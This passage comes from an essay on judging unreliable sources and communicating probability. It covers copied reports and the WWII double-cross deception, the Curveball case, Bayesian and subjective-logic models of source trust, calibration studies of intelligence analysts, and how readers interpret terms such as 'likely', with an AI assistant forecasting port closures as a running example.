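The assistant often won't know whether the pages copied each other. For a claim that started at even odds, even a 10% chance that all three pages share an origin lowers belief from 93% to 87%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 76%. The effect is large because copies of a mistaken post all repeat its mistake, while three independent reporters would rarely all make the same one. With the same 10% chance of copying, ten agreeing pages raise belief to only 76%, less than three pages do. Ten independent sources that are each wrong 30% of the time would hardly ever all agree, so their agreement suggests that they copied.

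When sources agree, *From Unreliable Sources* recommends working out why before asking whether the claim is true. The analyst first asks whether the agreement points to a common origin, then traces how the information travelled from that origin to each source, and only then identifies the origin. Sources who are hostile to each other are less likely to have shared a story. Differences in style and technical knowledge suggest separate channels, and so do some contradictions, although a deceiver can add contradictions on purpose.

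Sources can also agree without any contact because they want the same thing. The essay's example is Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, relied on Maronite Christian sources who said the population would welcome the Israelis as liberators. The losing side in a civil war usually wants a foreign army to step in, so each source would probably have said this whether or not it was true. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence of how the population would react. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources have different interests, and strongest when the claim harms the people making it.

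The Germans' difficulty in 1944 was that one adversary ran all the agents. Suppose a handler has three agents with r = 0.9 who all name the same landing site, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that the British control any given agent. If he treats the agents' loyalties as independent, his belief in that site rises from 50% to 94%. If he assumes the British control either all of them or none, it rises only to 74%, barely more than the 72% from one agent. Vukutu's *XX Foxiness* (2012), a blog post about Ben Macintyre's history of the operation, adds that many of the double agents invented sub-agents, so a handler might count one man as several informants.

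Besides using agents, the Allies placed inflatable equipment in south-east England for German aircrews to see. In *Second World War Deception*, Bacon studied six Allied deception operations and found that they worked partly because the Allies controlled all the key information channels and had good intelligence on how the enemy was reacting. German analysts who checked an agent's report against other channels were mostly checking one British story against another, and the British could see which parts the Germans believed.

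Before the Iraq war, intelligence services mistakenly treated one man's story as firm evidence. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi defector to Germany code-named Curveball, gave German intelligence a detailed account of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, described the laboratories to the UN Security Council, but they didn't exist. According to *From Unreliable Sources*, no independent witness supported the story, and the German and American services believed it partly because it was so detailed.

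The essay argues that the detail should have made them more doubtful, because a specific story has a lower prior probability than a general one. Iraq was much more likely to have some kind of banned weapon than to have these particular laboratories. If the prior probability of the laboratories was 5%, a single source would need to be 99.4% accurate to raise it to 90% under the yes-or-no rule.

McGrew gives a reason for caution about this argument. A witness who says that a certain lottery ticket won also makes a very specific claim, but nobody trusts him less for it, because a mistaken witness would have no reason to pick that number. A defector inventing a story does have a reason to pick hidden weapons, since he can guess what worries his listeners. The fit between Curveball's story and his listeners' worries was therefore a better reason for suspicion than the amount of detail. His case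 also shows that d has to cover sources who lie for their own purposes as well as those an enemy controls.

### Models that are uncertain about the source

The formula needs numbers for r and d, and nobody has reliable ones for a web page by a stranger. Formal models let the reader start with a guess about the source and revise it as reports arrive.

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models a source as either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose answers are unrelated to the truth. The user supplies the prior probability of the claim, the probability that the source is reliable, and the probability that a randomizer would assert the claim. If the report concerns only a consequence of the claim, such as cranes leaving the quay before a closure, the user also supplies the probability of that consequence with and without a closure.

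Each report changes both belief in the claim and trust in the source. For example, a surprising claim might have a prior of 10% and come from a source with a 50% chance of being reliable. If the source is unreliable, it answers at random and asserts the claim half the time. After the report, the claim's probability rises to 25%, while the probability that the source is reliable falls to 17%. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found experimental support for this model of how people revise their trust.

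Hanson, by contrast, would leave the source's letter grade unchanged until somebody found out whether the surprising claim was true. *From Unreliable Sources* goes further and calls it a fallacy to revise a source's reliability because its story agrees or disagrees with others. That seems too strong, since agreement between independent sources is some evidence that both are competent. But the essay is right that someone who controls two sources can make each look more reliable by having them agree.

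Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second report from the same source can support a hypothesis more than a report from a new source. In one example, two positive reports from a single instrument bring the probability of a hypothesis to 80%, while one report from each of two instruments brings it to 77%. This happens when trust is low and a randomizer would rarely give a positive report, because a second positive report is then good evidence that the instrument isn't a randomizer. The result makes sense for a thermometer, which takes a fresh reading each time. But a person who repeats a claim may only be sticking to a story, so applying the result to people would make persistent liars more credible.

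The model also has no category for liars. McGrew objects that real imperfect witnesses almost never answer at random. Most are trying to tell the truth but have poor eyesight or a poor memory, and those who avoid the truth don't answer at random either.

A model that allows for lying sources can still fail to detect them. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compared Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Erik Olsson that covers every degree of accuracy from perfect truthfulness to consistent lying. In their simulations, each reader started with a trust of about two-thirds and no view on the claim, then got ten reports from one source. Readers didn't discover a consistent liar under either model. A reader who trusts the source a little takes the first lie as evidence for the claim, then takes the second as evidence that the source is reliable, because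 it fits what the reader now believes. Readers who never revised their trust did almost as well as those who did.

Readers using Olsson's model dealt with liars better when told how often claims of this kind were true, but large errors remained. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can estimate reliability well without past outcomes to check. They also note that if readers revise their trust after every report, the result depends on the order of the reports. A deceiver who controls the timing could exploit this by sending the most believable reports first. Checking outcomes would expose a constant liar, but not a double agent whose controller is still sending true reports.

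Pope and colleagues use subjective logic, which records ignorance separately from doubt. An opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and includes a base rate to use where evidence is missing. The probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, strong conflicting evidence and no evidence can both give a probability of 50%, but the uncertainty is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

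They also show how to turn Admiralty grades into opinions. A B source gets a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.2, an E source gets 0.1 and 0.9, and an F source gets an uncertainty of 1. To combine a letter and a number, the analyst multiplies the claim's shares by the belief in the source and assigns whatever is left to uncertainty. Their example has three reports about the same fact:

| Report | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability (base rate 0.5) |
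|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source X, B3 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 58% |
| Source Y, C1 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 77% |
| Source Z, C1 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 77% |
| All three combined | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 72% |

Here the letter grade for the source's reliability limits how much weight the number grade for the claim's credibility can have. Icard proposes a formal procedure that starts with the credibility rating and then adjusts it for the source's reliability, which is closer to how Samet's captains interpreted the grades.

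The combined probability of 72% lies between the separate ones. Multiplying the three sets of odds, as for independent reports under Bayes' rule, would give 94%. Subjective logic treats the reports more like three measurements of one quantity, so agreement mainly reduces uncertainty. This gives a more cautious result, but copied reports can still inflate it. If Y's report arrives three times under different names, the probability rises from 77% to 87% and the uncertainty falls from 0.40 to 0.18. Pope and colleagues also convert their combined opinion back into a grade of A3, although no source was better than a B. The A now means the assessment is firm, but a reader used to the Admiralty Code could easily think it describes a source's record.

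They built this arithmetic into the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method by the CIA's Richards Heuer in which analysts test each piece of evidence against every plausible explanation. The analyst has to list all the possible explanations, exactly one of which is true, give each a base rate, and estimate how strongly each piece of evidence bears on each explanation. For example, krypton gas in an oil-producing Middle Eastern country may suggest a uranium enrichment programme, but engineers also use it to test pipelines for leaks. An analyst who considers only the first explanation will be far too confident in it.

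The method has some protection against deception. Heuer's original version drops evidence that barely distinguishes between the explanations, but Pope and colleagues keep it, because an adversary who fakes the strong evidence may overlook the weak evidence. The software can then warn the analyst when pieces of evidence support different explanations. The method also lowers trust in a source over time, so an old record counts for less than a recent one.

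A deceiver can get past these defences by making the evidence consistent. In 1944, false reports from several agents would have produced no warning as long as they matched each other and the dummy equipment. The calculation also fails if the analyst leaves out the true explanation, which may be that one adversary arranged all the evidence. Pope and colleagues leave the problem open, saying that further work has to consider an adversary's strategic goals when judging whether an anomaly is a sign of deception.

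## How well calibrated are intelligence analysts?

Combining reports with Bayes' rule requires sensible probabilities, which in an intelligence agency usually come from analysts. The best-studied analysts, in a Canadian government unit, were well calibrated and erred towards caution. Other analysts and officials have done much worse, and have often been overconfident.

### How to score a forecast

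The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Under absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same person could expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

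The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all forecast events that happened. It reflects how uncertain the events were, and the forecaster can't change it. The other two parts are calculated by grouping the forecasts by their stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between b and the share of events in each group that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Larger groups count for more in both averages.

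The three assistants that forecast port closures in the first section score as follows:

| Assistant | Variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (50% to everything) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Y (90% to true claims, 60% to false ones) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Z (80% and 20%, right four times in five) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |

Z has the best score, but no relabelling of Z's answers could improve it. Relabelling Y's answers as 100% and 0% would bring Y's score to a perfect 0.

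Another measure of discrimination, the area under the ROC curve, uses only the ranking of the forecaster's probabilities. It compares events that happened with events that didn't, one pair at a time, and is the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the event that happened a higher probability, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for X, 1 for Y and 0.8 for Z. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, recommends it to intelligence agencies because it separates the ability to recognise a threat from the willingness to raise an alarm.

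McClelland's example is two naval disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 an Iraqi jet that the US Navy had not judged hostile fired two missiles into the USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders more willing to fire. That would reduce missed threats but increase false alarms, without making anyone better at telling aircraft apart.

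### The Canadian forecasts

Intelligence agencies rarely keep scores like these. US reviewers grade reports against nine official standards but usually leave out the one on accuracy, according to *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025). Abbot Smith, a CIA analyst, once tried to count the agency's right and wrong estimates and wrote that "it proved to be impossible". Many forecasts were too hedged to count as right or wrong.

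Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had better data because one Canadian unit recorded numerical probabilities. From March 2005 to December 2011, fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa put probabilities beside their forecasts in internal drafts, using nine values from 0 to 10 out of ten. One forecast, for example, gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. The finished reports did not include the numbers. Managers reviewed each forecast and colleagues often commented, so the probabilities reflect the review process as much as the individual analyst's judgment.

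Two outside experts then judged what had happened. That left 1,514 forecasts with numbers and clear outcomes, and the analysts were on the right side of 50% for 94% of them. Their Brier score was 0.074 (a variance of 0.240, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus a calibration error of 0.016), and they scored 0.94 on the ranking measure. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, which Mandel and Barnes compare with about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts.

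Most of the remaining calibration error was underconfidence. Events the analysts thought likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909) but were just as underconfident. Analysts discriminated less well on harder questions than on easier ones (0.913 against 0.966) and were more underconfident, which is surprising because hard questions usually make people overconfident.

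Underconfidence was greater on important questions too, and Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains both patterns. An analyst who must defend a forecast to managers and sceptical officials will be careful, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. But the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't simply staying near the middle of the scale.

The researchers could score only clear forecasts, which may have been easier to get right. About 16% of the forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could". Counting all of those as 50% raises the Brier score to 0.097, which is still good. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts and translated the 2,013 with clear enough wording into numbers. They again found good calibration,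 good discrimination and underconfidence.

They also looked for signs that easy topics explained the results. The most prominent judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports weaker discrimination among forecasts of 5% or less, or 95% or more, than among less certain forecasts, even though the extreme forecasts should have been the easy ones. The bigger worry is that 44% of forecasts were worded too vaguely to score. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, add that much of the accuracy disappears if readers interpret the probability words for themselves.

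A much larger body of evidence, however, shows heavy overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were especially prone to false positives. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), one question asked for the chances that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. The bias was much the same among civilians and military officers, and among Americans and others.

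The difference most likely comes from how the two groups worked. The Canadians wrote about regions they specialised in, and managers checked their forecasts, while Friedman tested officials individually on a set of questions. The Canadian results are therefore good evidence for that unit's procedures but weaker evidence that intelligence work makes people cautious. Feedback may also matter, since two minutes of training significantly improved the performance of Friedman's officials.

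### Correcting underconfidence

If a unit is consistently underconfident, someone can correct its forecasts after the analysts have made them. Mandel and Barnes did this by raising the odds of each forecast to a power, a:

new odds = (old odds)ᵃ

A value of a above 1 pushes every probability away from 50%, and they found that 2.2 worked best. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3, which become 11.2 when raised to the power 2.2, or a probability of about 92%. The unit's scale did not include 92%, so they also tried rounding each adjusted forecast to the nearest value the analysts used. Under that rule, 60% becomes 75%, 75% becomes 90% and 90% becomes 100%, with matching changes below 50%.

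The typical gap between stated probabilities and outcomes fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2 with the formula and 4.6 with the simpler rule. The gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller, because a was fitted to the same forecasts used to test it. The researchers warn other agencies to study their own records before applying a correction. The same correction would make Friedman's officials even more overconfident.

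Neither correction improves discrimination, and the simpler rule loses a little information by turning both 90% and 100% into 100%. It also presents 90% forecasts as certain.

### Analysts' reports and a prediction market

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared forecasts in conventional US intelligence reports with those of a prediction market. In the market, analysts from several agencies used points to trade shares in possible events, and the price of a share served as a probability. The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them on the market. Because the reports expressed likelihood in words, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. These readers also gave their own forecasts before and after reading.

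The market's average absolute error was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports. Market participants had newer information because the questions were posted weeks or months after the reports were published. But the market's lead was largest when this delay was shortest, so newer information probably wasn't the main reason for it.

Neither set of forecasts was well calibrated:

| Probability given | Share that happened, reports | Share that happened, market |
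|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 21% | 3% |
| 20–40% | 3% | 11% |
| 40–60% | 9% | 30% |
| 60–80% | 33% | 27% |
| 80–100% | 60% | 100% |

The bottom row is based on only five or six questions, but in the middle rows both the reports and the market predicted too many events. The reports' calibration error was 0.097, about six times that of the Canadian forecasts. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually hard.

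Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, doubted that the reports had received a fair test. The five readers had written down their own forecasts just before they inferred probabilities from the reports, and he found a correlation of 0.52 between the two. He also found that the readers' own forecasts, made without a crowd's help, were about as accurate as the market's. The readers' Brier score was 0.194 before they read the reports, against 0.188 for the market, and it improved to 0.150 afterwards.

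Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* that two forecasts of the same events will normally agree to some extent. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's forecast will produce two similar lists, even if the copying is unbiased. They therefore compared each reader's interpretations with the other readers' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.26, against 0.43 when both came from the same reader. They concluded that bias explained roughly 12% of the variation in the interpretations. They also said they had meant to score the reports as readers understood them, regardless of what the writers meant.

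They are right about the correlation, but Mandel's comparison of the readers with the market is harder to answer. The result depends on the measure used. The readers' first forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.371, clearly worse than the market's, but absolute error rewards exaggerated forecasts, so the Brier score is the fairer test. The study therefore doesn't establish that a market forecasts better than individual analysts.

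Readers sometimes disagreed widely about what a report was forecasting. At least two readers interpreted the report for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. The evidence in the reports may have been more useful than the conclusions. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's apparent forecast after reading it, and 32 of those changes were improvements.

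### Does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses help?

US and British agencies teach analysts a simpler version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses than the one Pope and colleagues built into software. The analyst fills in a table of explanations and evidence, then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring evidence in favour. An explanation that fits four items very well and conflicts strongly with a fifth therefore ranks below one that fits almost nothing but conflicts only mildly with one item.

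*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the method on 50 British analysts. Half had just learned it and had to use it, while the other half could work however they liked. They had to judge which of four tribes a captive belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the captive had. Under Bayes' rule, treating the traits as independent, the correct probabilities were 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

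The average error was 0.26 for analysts trained in the method and 0.21 for those who weren't, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did worse than an analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each of the four tribes a 25% probability, which would have produced an error of about 0.14. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group.

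The trained analysts were much better at judging which traits were informative, but their probabilities were no more accurate. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work and found a likely reason. Only three of the 25 trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the other 25. Analysis of competing hypotheses has no step for such base rates. Nine of the trained analysts also reached conclusions that didn't match their own tables.

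Simple arithmetic helped more than the training did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses five points. The adjustment cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers cut it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Groups of three gave most of the benefit of averaging.

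Averaging would have produced some of that improvement without any expertise, because it pulls the answers towards 25% each. It reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But it also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the right order, which didn't happen with random answers. This means the analysts did know something about the captive that their individual mistakes had hidden.

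### Accuracy when someone is trying to deceive

All these studies score final judgments. None measures how often claims graded B2 turn out to be true, which is the feedback Samet wanted evaluators to have. A unit could produce well-calibrated forecasts while its analysts ignored inaccurate grades.

None of these studies measures accuracy under deliberate deception either. In the tribe experiment, analysts were told that the captive had taken a truth serum, which ruled out deception. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence is sometimes "intentionally misleading". Some foreign governments surely tried to mislead the Canadian analysts, but Mandel and Barnes didn't score those cases separately.

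A good average score could easily hide errors caused by deception. Suppose that deceivers led the Canadian analysts to give a 90% probability to 15 events that didn't happen. Those forecasts would add only 0.008 to the unit's Brier score, even if they were the 15 that mattered most.

A score also leaves out any event that nobody forecast. In 1951 British officials reviewed 36 of their assessments of communist intentions and found only three that were wrong. But as Riehle notes, they had completely missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South. If an adversary keeps an attack secret, analysts may not make a forecast that can be scored.

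The statistical corrections could make deception more damaging. If a planted document leads an underconfident analyst to say 75%, the Canadian correction would raise that to 90%. Averaging three analysts' answers won't remove the error if all three have read the same document. Researchers could test this by rerunning the tribe experiment without the truth serum and telling the analysts that some captives lie.

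## How do readers understand words such as "likely"?

Most agencies publish forecasts using words such as "very likely" and leave readers to supply the numbers. Readers disagree widely about what these words mean, and they tend to understand the stronger ones as closer to 50% than the writer intended. A well-calibrated forecast can therefore leave readers with badly calibrated estimates. Printing a numerical range beside the word helps a good deal, while a table of definitions that readers have to look up helps much less.

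### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies judged a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year to be a "serious possibility". Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed to the wording, said about 65%. The planning staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

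About twenty specialists had worked on the draft before it reached the heads of the agencies, and apparently none had noticed the disagreement. The vague phrase may have helped them agree, because people who expected an attack and people who thought one unlikely could both accept it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided that estimates needed a fixed vocabulary. They began by attaching odds to 11 phrases, but gave this up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels:

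| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

An event with a 15% chance falls between the bottom two levels of Kent's scale. Kent also accepted synonyms, so "highly likely" counted as almost certain and "we believe" counted as probable. A reader without his list would be unlikely to guess that "we believe" meant about 75%.

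Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for their flavour. Kent replied that writers who used such phrases were hinting at odds without stating them. But he conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the words.

When 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers answered a questionnaire in the early 1960s, they largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible". In the draft CIA paper, Kent complains that specialists who interpreted aerial photographs used "possible" for what he would call probable, and "probable" for what he would call almost certain.

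### The American and British tables

US agencies now follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

| US term | US range | British term | British range |
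|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
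| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps between the British ranges suit estimates that nobody can make to the nearest percentage point, but they leave no term for an even chance. "Realistic possibility" also breaks Kent's first rule, that writers should never put an adjective before "possibility". The phrase means slightly less than even odds, but a reader who hasn't seen the yardstick could easily take it to mean 20%.

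Other organisations assign different probability ranges to these words. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several scales, including those of NATO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" in an American report and "highly likely" in a British one, but only "likely" on the NATO and IPCC scales. Someone who reads both American and NATO reports would have to remember which scale applies to each.

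Analysts don't always use the tables either. A former US analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments says in *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, that only a tiny percentage used the official framework. The analyst proposes four bands instead of seven, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied used nine values and were well calibrated, so seven levels don't seem too many for trained people. Four might still be better if analysts would use them.

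### Do readers follow the tables?

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the wording used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences from a 2007 IPCC report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC meant, and the lowest and highest probabilities it could have meant. The IPCC defined "very likely" as above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%.

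Some volunteers saw only the words, and some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The rest saw a numerical range beside each term. In the two groups without numbers in the text, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official range. With numbers in the text, 41% still did. These are the middle answers:

| Term | IPCC definition | Median without numbers in the text | Median with numbers |
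|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no numbers, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%. Some sentences were hard to follow, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent, but double negatives probably don't explain much of the confusion. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

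The pattern holds well beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most respondents took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Putting numbers in the text doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms and made interpretations more similar across languages.

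The error matters for decisions. Suppose a well-calibrated writer uses "very likely" for events that happen 95% of the time, and a reader takes it to mean 70%. The writer's forecasts would get an average Brier score of about 0.05, but the same forecasts as the reader understands them would get 0.11. The reader would also plan for a failure rate of 30% when the real rate is 5%.

The IPCC's overlapping definitions caused some of the trouble. "Likely" covers everything above 66%, so it includes events that are also "very likely", but a reader may reasonably assume that a writer who says only "likely" means to rule out 95%. Climate change is also politically divisive, and in later surveys people's interpretations of the words were related to their ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

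*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) avoided both problems by using the American table, whose ranges don't overlap, with eight sentences from US intelligence reports. The 924 participants were members of the public, just over half from Australia. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the table, and a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the word. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

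Wintle and colleagues measured how far each person's lowest-to-highest range overlapped with the official one. Their formula penalised people for being more precise than the table. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% got an overlap score of only 60%, although that range lies entirely within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, rescored the data without this penalty:

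| What readers saw | Best estimates inside the official range | Overlap, original scoring | Overlap, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 59% | 32% | 51% |
| Word with a link to the table | 64% | 39% | 60% |
| Word with a pop-up range | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Word with the range in brackets | 82% | 66% | 82% |

Brackets performed best by a wide margin on every measure. The link and the pop-up did poorly partly because people ignored them. Only 47% of those with the link clicked it, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. Participants with the pop-up had explicit instructions to use it, but fewer than half said they had. Among people who did use these features, overlap on the original scoring was 44% for the link and 49% for the pop-up, still well below the 66% for brackets, even though people who look things up are probably more careful readers than average.

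The brackets helped, but almost a fifth of readers' best estimates of what the authors meant by "likely" still fell outside the range, even though it was on the screen when the researchers asked. Some of these readers may have misunderstood the percentages, since people who did better on a short numeracy test also followed the table more closely. Others may have given their own view of how likely the event was.

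Readers agreed less about negative terms than positive ones. Their best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest that a positive phrase makes people think of reasons the event might happen, while a negative phrase makes them think of it not happening, without indicating what would happen instead. Calling a disaster "unlikely" may therefore be one of the less dependable ways to warn of a 20% risk.

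Another remedy is to change the table of definitions to fit how readers already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) used Americans' everyday use of the IPCC's four terms to set new boundaries between them. They then tested these boundaries on answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the IPCC's own.

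Part of this gain arises because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider, so readers' estimates fall within them more easily. A wider range also gives the reader less information, because a "very likely" that starts at 80% rules out less than one that starts at 90%. Still, a definition that most readers get wrong has little value. The American table's wider ranges probably explain much of why Wintle's participants did better than Budescu's.

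### How likely, and how good is the basis?

An intelligence assessment can come with a confidence level, usually high, moderate or low, that describes the basis for the judgment. The UK government has analysts consider the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-moving the situation is. It says the rating can also show how easily a judgment might change.

An assistant that says 50% because it has found only an anonymous post and a denial should report low confidence, since one phone call could move its forecast to 5% or 95%. If a port's managers are certain to close one of two terminals and have said they will choose by lot, each terminal's chance of closing stays at 50% until the draw.

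US agencies have found it hard to keep confidence separate from probability. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A paper written in 2019 and released by the National Intelligence University (2024) found that the rule hadn't ended the confusion. Agencies agreed on the three confidence levels but not on the criteria for assigning them. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be trying to deceive them. Most products seemed to default to "moderate".

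The paper calls the two ideas "separate but not separable" and illustrates this with two invented countries. Analysts may sensibly say that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have moderate confidence in this. The paper argues that it would be nonsensical to say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that they have low confidence. This is right about invasions, because they are rare and near-certainty about one requires strong evidence. But an assistant that knows only that the port opens nearly every Friday can reasonably put the chance of it opening this Friday at 95% while admitting that it has no information about this particular week.

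Readers have as much difficulty as the agencies in separating probability from confidence. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, found that both intelligence analysts and members of the public conflated the two. When a report expresses low confidence, readers should normally consider a wider range of probabilities around the same central estimate, but participants changed the central estimate more than the width of the range. Changing the estimate makes some sense near the ends of the scale, since a forecast of 97% has far more room to fall than to rise, but a forecast of 60% with low confidence should stay near 60%. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, also warns that decision-makers may misinterpret how the two relate.

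Readers could make the same mistake with any two-part rating, including the Admiralty Code. A haulier who sees "low confidence" beside an 85% estimate and lowers it to 70% has discounted for thin evidence twice if the assistant had already allowed for it. Samet's captains were right to consider the source's letter when they estimated a probability, because nobody had yet combined it with the number. Once an assistant has combined them, the letter mainly helps the reader decide whether to look for more evidence.

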